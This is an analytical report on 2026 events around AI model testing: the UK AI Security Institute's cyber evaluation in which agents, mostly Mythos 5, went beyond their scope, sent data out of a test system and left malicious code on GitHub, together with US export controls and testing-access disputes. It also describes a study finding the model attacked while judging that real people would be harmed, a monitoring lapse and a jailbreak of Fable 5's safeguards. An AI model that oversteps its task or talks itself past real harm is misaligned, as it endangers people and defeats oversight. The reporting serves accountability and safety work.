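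The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, so they did not escape from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the models' full ability. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

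On the morning of 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all related evaluations and isolated the affected machines. Later that day the institute disabled access to the models for all its users and briefed the NCSC, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. It went unnoticed for up to three days because the institute was relying on general security monitoring and had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

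The institute found no evidence of harm to anyone. The project's maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that a few actions had a limited effect outside the test, and that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. It reported the incident to GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users involved.

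### What the institute changed

The institute promised to control internet access more tightly and require a specific justification for it. It also promised real-time monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions, and evaluations designed on the assumption that a capable model may overstep its limits. It planned extra checks that each task could be solved within its limits, and an outside review by METR. By early August, it had scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations to find out whether it had missed similar behaviour.

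AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it did this work. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three main changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluations that week. The pause had lasted about two months, a long time when companies were releasing new models every few weeks.

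The institute separately investigated why the model had acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original evaluation in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies, but the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

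This weakens the most comforting explanation of the incident, that the agent mistook real people for characters in an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's written reasoning suggests that it thinks it is in a simulation. Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe in its own assessment, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

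### A case for outside testing, or against this tester?

The institute argued that the incident was an example of the work it exists to do, which is to uncover such behaviour before developers widely deploy more capable models. This argument has considerable merit, because an outside body saw a troubling tendency in two companies' models, published its finding within a week, and then investigated the causes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but thought the institute should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

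But the institute had set out to compare two cyber ranges, and it learned of the deception only because its security team spotted odd network traffic. It is also unclear whether the test caught the problem before release, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to approved partners. iTnews reported that these partners get it without the classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. The institute's statement that the tested configurations were not commercially available may therefore be less reassuring than it sounds.

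Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thought talk of AI "going rogue" obscured the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that the institute had put no limits on the agents' network access, but not that they then attacked real targets. This criticism explains how the agents could reach real people, but explains less well why some of them overstepped when they could have solved the task as intended.

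Other organisations had made comparable mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in July in which their models reached real systems during tests. On the day of the institute's announcement, OpenAI disclosed another, in which its models broke into a real website during tests by the security firm Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left each side with different expectations. The cases differed in other ways, but all of them lacked proper monitoring, in the view of Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said.

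The critics are right about monitoring, and the institute largely agreed with them. It admitted that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It already restricted network access in its other evaluations, but not adequately in its cyber tests, where it was asking models to carry out attacks. The lapse also did more damage to the institute than it would have done to a regulator, because the institute relies on the companies' goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model with its filters off has good reason to ask how well the tester can contain it.

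These failures are a reason for the institute and the developers to agree on common security rules before a test begins. The developers' own evaluations had failed in similar ways, so the failures don't justify leaving the tests to them. Anthropic told Scientific American that the field needed stronger, shared standards for evaluation environments.

### Did the incident cost the institute its access?

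Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon after the July incident, but neither the company nor the British government publicly said that the incident was the reason. In August Anthropic had said it looked forward to working with the institute to understand the incident. On 31 August, the day before the release, it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which said that the model in the British test "had been deliberately given internet access" and that Anthropic's own analysis was continuing.

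Early press coverage offered a different explanation. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that British officials feared American companies were becoming protectionist, and that Anthropic had not explained its decision. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the company had given similar American organisations access, so it had not stopped outside testing altogether. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

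The institute's pause in testing is the best circumstantial evidence for a link between the incident and Anthropic's decision not to send it Mythos 5.1. When the model came out, the institute had suspended its highest-risk cyber tests and was still rebuilding their security, so Anthropic had a practical reason not to send it a model known for hacking. But the institute also tests for other risks, so the pause would not explain why it didn't get the model at all. The incident may have contributed to the decision, but no public evidence shows that it did.

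## June to August 2026: Washington begins to decide who may use new models

The White House's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic changed over the summer, before it asked them in September to put American testers ahead of British ones. At the start of June, the US government was inviting developers to show it new models. By the middle of the month it had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and in July it was reportedly choosing which organisations could use the most powerful models. Only the removal of Anthropic's models rested on a legal order. OpenAI and Anthropic complied with other restrictions that no known order required.

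### Testing, policy and export licences

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government early access to new models. The arrangement was voluntary, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Three parts of the government with different powers mattered most in what followed.

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. They agreed to provide major new models before and after release, and to work with it on research into risks and safeguards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made agreements that also cover testing before release. CAISI can tell a developer what it found and advise other officials, but it has no power to stop a release.

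The ONCD is a policy office and does not test models, but it has considerable influence over CAISI. In June, for example, it instructed CAISI to stop publishing evaluations.

The legal power used in June belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports and, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. A company that negotiates voluntary tests with CAISI is therefore dealing with a department that can also restrict its sales.

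### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. US officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

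Three days later, on a Friday evening, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it "must submit an application" for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

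Lutnick relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's home country.

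In an "is informed" letter, such as this one, the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of semiconductors to China. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

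Lutnick said the danger was foreign military intelligence but did not explain why these two models posed it. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, and the government published no evidence against it at the time.

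On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for that evidence in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether other models had the same ability and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

### Who lost access

The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its older models remained available. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

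The order also hurt people the government presumably wanted to help. Chatham House pointed out that it barred cyber defenders in partner countries from using the models. American security teams lost access too, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software had to find out which of their tools were sending it requests.

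British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had been using, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that Britain had "zero chance" of an exemption.

Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* named two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos. The European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, had been about to join Project Glasswing, but Anthropic told the agency it would no longer get access. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep using Mythos Preview.

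### Did the AISI keep its access?

The AISI probably lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, though neither government seems to have confirmed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order's definition of a foreign national includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. That would include a British government body, and Anthropic had in any case switched the models off for all users.

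On 16 June the minister who told the House of Lords about the institute's pre-release tests also said that both models were now "unavailable worldwide", according to Westminster Brief. She did not mention an exception for the institute. Ten days later the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but this would not have restored the British institute's access. The institute may have kept access to Mythos Preview throughout, as Cisco and Dragos did.

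The interruption must have ended by late July, when the institute was running Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges. It did not prevent any known pre-release test, because the institute had finished that work by 9 June. But the institute may have missed the chance to check Anthropic's repair. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards, but did not mention a British test of the new ones.

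### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, writing that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back online the next day.

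By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the change, which would mean that the government's own testers did not share the alarm that had led to the order.

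Anthropic also made a series of commitments to the US government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give designated officials expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to work with the testers.
- It would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it built in response.
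- It would provide computing power for government testing and research.

Anthropic had already been doing some of this work for nearly two years. The company did not describe the new promises as a condition of getting its models back, but they were probably part of the agreement. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests.

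Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it did not go back to choosing Mythos 5's users alone. It restored the model only to the American organisations approved on 26 June, and said it was coordinating with the government to restore access for its other American and foreign partners.

### GPT-5.6 and the July reports

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without receiving any known order. On 26 June it announced that it had shown the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do and, at the government's request, would release them first to a "small group of trusted partners", whose identities it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release in the following weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

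Three weeks later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government's role was becoming permanent. Two people familiar with the matter said officials were deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic had previously made these choices through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. One source said future releases under such programmes would require the government's explicit approval of each partner.

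The report linked this change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the administration had launched that week. Its stated purpose was to have the government and companies find and fix software weaknesses together. Trump's June order had provided for such a clearinghouse, and Anthropic had promised to take part. A source told CNBC that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of approving who got new models. That would be a much larger role, and there is little public evidence for it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) made the same claim but was summarising CNBC's report, so it is not separate confirmation.

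A White House official denied to CNBC that the White House approves private companies' releases, and said that any testing or meetings are voluntary and that the companies alone decide "timing and scope". This is hard to reconcile with the report that officials were vetting partners, since the scope of a release includes who receives the model. The denial may still be accurate in a narrow legal sense, if the companies were asking for approval that no law required them to seek.

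| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump asks developers for early access to models | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Order, with penalties |
| 26 June | Commerce Department exempts trusted partners for Mythos 5 | Partial relaxation of the order |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 after a government request | Request |
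| 30 June | Commerce Department withdraws the licence requirement | End of the order |
| July | Officials reportedly choose who can use restricted models | No known order; White House says companies decide |

A company that has just seen a competitor lose two products for 18 days has good reason to agree to a government request. A request is also easier for the government to defend than an order. When Lutnick used his legal powers, he had to cite a law, members of Congress could question his reading of it, and a customer could sue. A private request may leave nothing for a court to review, and the government can still say that the company chose freely. The White House made a private request in September when it asked about British testers.

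### The administration's case

A model that finds unknown flaws in software will find them in the systems that run power grids, hospitals and banks. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have an advantage, because they can exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write a fix and get every affected organisation to install it. Giving the model first to the people who protect critical systems lets them fix some of the flaws before attackers can use it.

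Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted this reasoning when they set up Glasswing and Daybreak. The remaining dispute was over who should choose the first users. The government has a serious claim because it knows things about foreign intelligence services that companies do not, and can better judge which systems the country most needs to protect. A company may also be tempted to favour its largest customers. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

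Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. It argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, so officials who fear a leak can stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Customers lose some weeks of use if the suspension is mistaken, but nobody can take back an attack method once a hostile intelligence service has it. Foreign developers can also use a model's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has often warned about.

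These arguments support the staged release of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 better than they support the order of 12 June. Fable 5 was already on general release with its safeguards in place, and suspending it took a useful tool from defenders as well as attackers. The exemption of 26 June fitted the government's reasoning much better, because it gave priority to the operators of American infrastructure.

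### The critics' case

The main legal objection is that using a model over the internet is not exporting it. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown found those opinions still posted on the department's website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

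Harvard Law Review also answers the argument from distillation. The export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it, with much labor. If object code does not count as controlled technology despite that possibility, it is hard to see why a model's answers should count because they could be used for distillation.

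The order's reach was another weakness. Lutnick applied a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, and Lutnick withdrew it a week later. Anthropic had complied within hours, but the order might well have failed in court.

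Critics also doubted that such controls could work. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, which software lacks. The security experts noted in their letter that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was freely available and, in their view, not far behind Anthropic's. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". If foreign models are only slightly behind, holding back American ones gives defenders a short head start at best, and may send customers to Chinese suppliers.

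The most damaging part for allies was that their status counted for so little. Britain had tested both models before release and still could not get an exemption. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, later argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relied on the AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", TNW reported. His judgement goes further than the summer's events justify, because the AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by late July. In late August it also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, according to a Cabinet Office statement to ITPro.

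## September 2026: a model is withheld and the White House asks to go first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the AI Security Institute. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models that the institute reportedly did not receive, and a British official confirmed that the White House wanted American testers to see new models first. The White House's request probably explains much of what happened in September, but not all of it, because the institute tested OpenAI's most powerful model at about the time Anthropic withheld its own.

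### The launch of Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 run on identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards. Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, while Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cyber security and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In its launch post, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

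Jones reported that Anthropic planned to give access through two schemes, one for defensive security professionals and another, which it had developed with the US government, for life scientists. The security scheme did not yet include Mythos 5.1 on launch day, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The nationality limit covered only direct use of the model. Anthropic offered all its Claude Enterprise customers Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan software for flaws.

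The institute had good reason to want Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic called the strongest at hacking of any model it had released. In one of the company's tests, it turned known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5, though the test left out some of the browser's defences. In another test, on open-source software, it gained the highest level of control over 17 programs, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. The two models were about equally good at finding flaws, so most of the improvement was in exploiting them, which helps attackers more than defenders.

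Its behaviour also needed an outside check. Mythos 5 had taken most of the unsanctioned actions in the institute's July incident. In later simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to Ticong. Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict the model's real-world behaviour. It also acknowledged in its system card that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught the recent cases of models misbehaving in cyber evaluations.

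Some outsiders did test the model before release. METR, the research non-profit, had ten working days with it and could read its reasoning. Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Three companies attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours of work. Anthropic does not mention the institute in its accounts of these tests.

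### From GPT-6 Astra to the White House request

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September, two days after Anthropic's launch. OpenAI classifies Astra's hacking ability as "critical", according to Jones. The following week the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the institute. The Cabinet Office did not dispute this. It told ITPro that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested Astra before public release "only last week".

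On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations in New York the same day.

Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It identified the ONCD as the source of the request. On 25 September a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, as Stan noted, so the evidence for the request comes from both governments. No published account gives the date of the request.

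The request concerned the order of testing. As reported, the White House did not ask the companies to exclude the institute permanently, and it left open whether the institute would test models before or after launch.

The evidence about what the institute tested in September is uneven:

| Model | Launch | Did the AISI test it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Financial Times report, which the Cabinet Office did not dispute; the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
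| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office statement |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press report, unconfirmed by Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press report, unconfirmed by OpenAI |

Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. The reports were specifically about that model, so it is unclear whether Anthropic let the institute try Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. The Cabinet Office's statement establishes that Astra was tested, but not how long the test lasted or whether OpenAI removed the model's safeguards for it.

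The evidence that the companies withheld the 22 September models is much weaker than some headlines suggested. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that the institute would not get access to them and called this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The article's headline claimed only that the companies "could" withhold them. The article relied on Politico's report of the request, and neither company had replied when ITPro asked for confirmation. The request makes it likely that the institute did not get the models before launch, but it does not prove that either company complied. Compliance is less certain for OpenAI, which had given the institute Astra only weeks before.

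### Who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1?

Early reports attributed the decision to Anthropic. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had "declined to submit" its model. British officials likewise spoke of a protectionist shift among American technology companies.

Anthropic also had its own reasons to hold back. Ticong reported that after the summer's incidents it had paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. It had also not finished reviewing the institute's transcripts of the July incident, and a cautious company might well wait for the results before giving the same testers a stronger model with its filters off. But these reasons, like the institute's own pause in testing, applied mainly to cyber tests. Anthropic could still have let the institute try to break Fable 5.1's safeguards,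 as it allowed contractors to do.

A request from Washington would better explain why American testers got the model and British ones did not. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. Anthropic's launch post also fits this explanation, because it says the company needs to coordinate with the US government before adding foreign partners, which means Anthropic is not choosing them alone. In the July report that Constantin summarised, CNBC's sources had already said officials were vetting the users of restricted models.

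This explanation has two weaknesses. If the request already applied to all new models at the start of September, OpenAI should have had to wait before giving Astra to the institute, unless American officials had finished with it. Also, neither Washington's involvement nor a restricted release had been enough to exclude the British before. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June "in collaboration with the US government", also for a small group of users, and the institute tested it before its release and again in July. Ticong asked what made Mythos 5.1 different, and neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly answered.

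Since the June launch, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new ones. The institute had also lost control of a test involving an Anthropic model. The most likely explanation is that Washington asked Anthropic to hold the model back, or made its wishes clear enough, and that Anthropic had little reason to argue for the institute, whose July evaluation had gone wrong.

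The date of the request would help settle this. If the ONCD made it before 1 September, Anthropic was probably complying with it when it withheld Mythos 5.1. If the request came later, Anthropic withheld the model without a formal request, and the White House then asked both companies to do the same.

### Was it policy for "every new frontier model"?

The senior administration official justified the request to Politico, in remarks quoted by Stan, by saying that the developers were American companies and that going first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

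It can't have been policy for long. Trump's order of 2 June set out a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a broader release. In late June, OpenAI executives said that no such framework existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. On 4 August the administration was still meeting technology leaders to finalise a security review, and it was unclear whether it would ever publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The official may have been describing an informal practice from the summer or a rule only a few weeks old, and outsiders cannot check which because no policy has been published.

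Earlier practice was different. In 2024 the British institute tested one Anthropic model before the Americans had signed an access agreement with the company, and joint tests followed later that year. An administration is entitled to change its predecessor's practice, but its official presented this change as routine.

"Every" is also hard to reconcile with the reported request. Press reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, though Google is also American and its most powerful models are closed, so the August review was supposed to apply to them. Google may have received an undisclosed request, or the White House may have been more concerned about the hacking abilities of the other two companies' models.

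The British test of Astra does not by itself contradict the official. OpenAI could have shown the model to American officials early enough for them to finish testing before the British began. It had been working with the administration on the release of its earlier model since before the June export order, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No public account gives the order in which the two governments tested Astra.

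The official's explanation, a policy of American priority, is incomplete whether or not the Americans went first with Astra. If they did, their review still left time for a British test before launch, so the policy would not explain why the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks after its release. If they did not, the policy did not cover every new frontier model.

### Washington's case

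The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. This is the summer's argument for giving American defenders a head start, now applied to testers. Each additional organisation that holds a model also increases the risk that it will leak or be misused. The 2023 Bletchley statement partly supports Washington's position, because in it each government accepted a particular responsibility for testing models developed in its own country.

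The July incident could have strengthened this case, though the official quoted by Politico did not give it as a reason. The institute was still rebuilding its security when Mythos 5.1 came out, and an American official could reasonably have wanted to check that work before approving further access. But the institute's lapse would not justify a rule for every new model.

The security argument is strongest for a model that will stay restricted, such as Mythos 5.1, and much weaker for one like Astra, which OpenAI was about to release to the public. Once a model is on general sale, criminals can sign up to use it, so keeping it from a government laboratory protects almost nothing.

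It also equates testing with distribution. The institute can test a model without giving it to British companies. The two governments could test at the same time under common security rules, as they did in 2024. That would give the Americans their review without making the British wait, although it would not answer the objection that an additional tester adds some risk of a leak.

### Britain's case and the fear of protectionism

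The British government did not publicly criticise Anthropic or protest to Washington. The Cabinet Office said that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that Britain would continue to test the most advanced models, according to ITPro. The government's restraint makes sense because its institute relies on companies' goodwill. As a result, the strongest complaints came from unnamed officials speaking to newspapers and from people outside government.

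Britain's claim to test early rests partly on the use of American models in British hospitals and banks. The British government has to prepare for what those models can do, even though it has no control over their development. Its institute had also tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and had found behaviour in Mythos 5 that the company's own evaluations had missed. According to one commentator in TNW, the institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If that is right, making it wait leaves some of the best available testers idle during the weeks when their findings would be most useful.

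Officials' fear of protectionism had some basis. Anthropic offered direct use of its strongest model only to American organisations, which could give American laboratories and security firms a commercial advantage. The anonymous official's appeal to the developers' nationality is unlikely to have reassured officials in London. But Fable 5.1 was on general sale, and Anthropic said it wanted to add foreign partners. Protectionism also normally means shielding domestic businesses from foreign rivals, and the institute does not compete with American companies. In the institute's case, the evidence suggests instead that the American government wants to control a security asset.

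Ruberry described a broader British fear that only the US government would review frontier AI. This would matter even if American testers were excellent, because different teams ask different questions and Britain would have to accept the results of a government that was disclosing little about its review process.

The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, suggesting on X that the country might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship". Neither government gave this as a reason. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system and wrote that an institute in this position "has no teeth".

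When only Mythos 5.1 was in question, TNW took a more reassuring view. It suggested that withholding the model might be a one-off decision, especially as the institute had just tested Astra, and that Anthropic's next launch would show whether it was. That launch, Opus 5.5, came the same month, and if the press reports about it are right, the decision was not a one-off.

### What the companies said

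Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. Anthropic's launch post is therefore the closest thing to a public explanation of its decision, but it discusses customers' access to Mythos 5.1 and does not mention the institute.

OpenAI had been more open in June, when it limited a release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". The Information obtained the memo, and Axios quoted it. Altman was writing about limits on customers, so the memo does not show what OpenAI thought of making British testers wait.

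The companies had understandable reasons to stay silent. Criticising the White House could have put their next releases at risk, while defending the request would have offended another government they wanted to work with. But their silence left the public unable to tell whether they had made a voluntary commercial decision or complied with a foreign government's wishes.

### What a late start costs the testers

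The main drawback of testing a model after launch is that testers can no longer influence its release. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, including versions unavailable to the public, along with early safeguards and internal security information. According to Ticong, the researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

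The institute also could not replace Mythos 5.1 by buying access to Fable 5.1. When Fable 5.1's filters detect a request related to hacking, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic found that the two models' results on cyber tasks were nearly identical. A British team using the public product could try to break the filters, but unless it succeeded, it would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. To find out what Mythos 5.1 could do on a cyber range, the institute needed Anthropic to provide the version without these safeguards.

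The harm from a delay also depends on who can use the model. Few people had direct access to Mythos 5.1, so testing it late probably put the public in less danger than testing a widely available model late. The delay did more harm to the government's preparations. When the British official spoke to Bloomberg in September, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 24 days, and ministers still had no British measurement of how much better it was at attacking networks.

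Even a short American review can use up much of the time before a launch. Suppose a developer provides a model 30 days before release, the period in Trump's order. That leaves about 21 working days. If the Americans take 11 of them, the British have ten, as many as METR had with Mythos 5.1. METR ran a small number of tests in that time and called its assessment preliminary. If the Americans take the full 30 days, the British start on launch day unless the developer postpones the release.

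By then the next model may be close to launch. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. If the institute had received Mythos 5.1 on launch day and tested it for ten working days, it would have finished on 14 September, leaving eight days to write up the results before Opus 5.5 launched.

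## October 2026: how access was restored and what was promised

On 24 September, Politico reported an American hold on British testing, and on 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped it. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech in London and published a written statement, presenting the institute's access as the product of weeks of work. Britain probably regained its access, but neither government published any terms, and Narayan promised less than many headlines implied.

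### The talks that ministers credit

Narayan said in his written statement that Britain had worked on the problem with the AI companies and the US government at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland, and during discussions at the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

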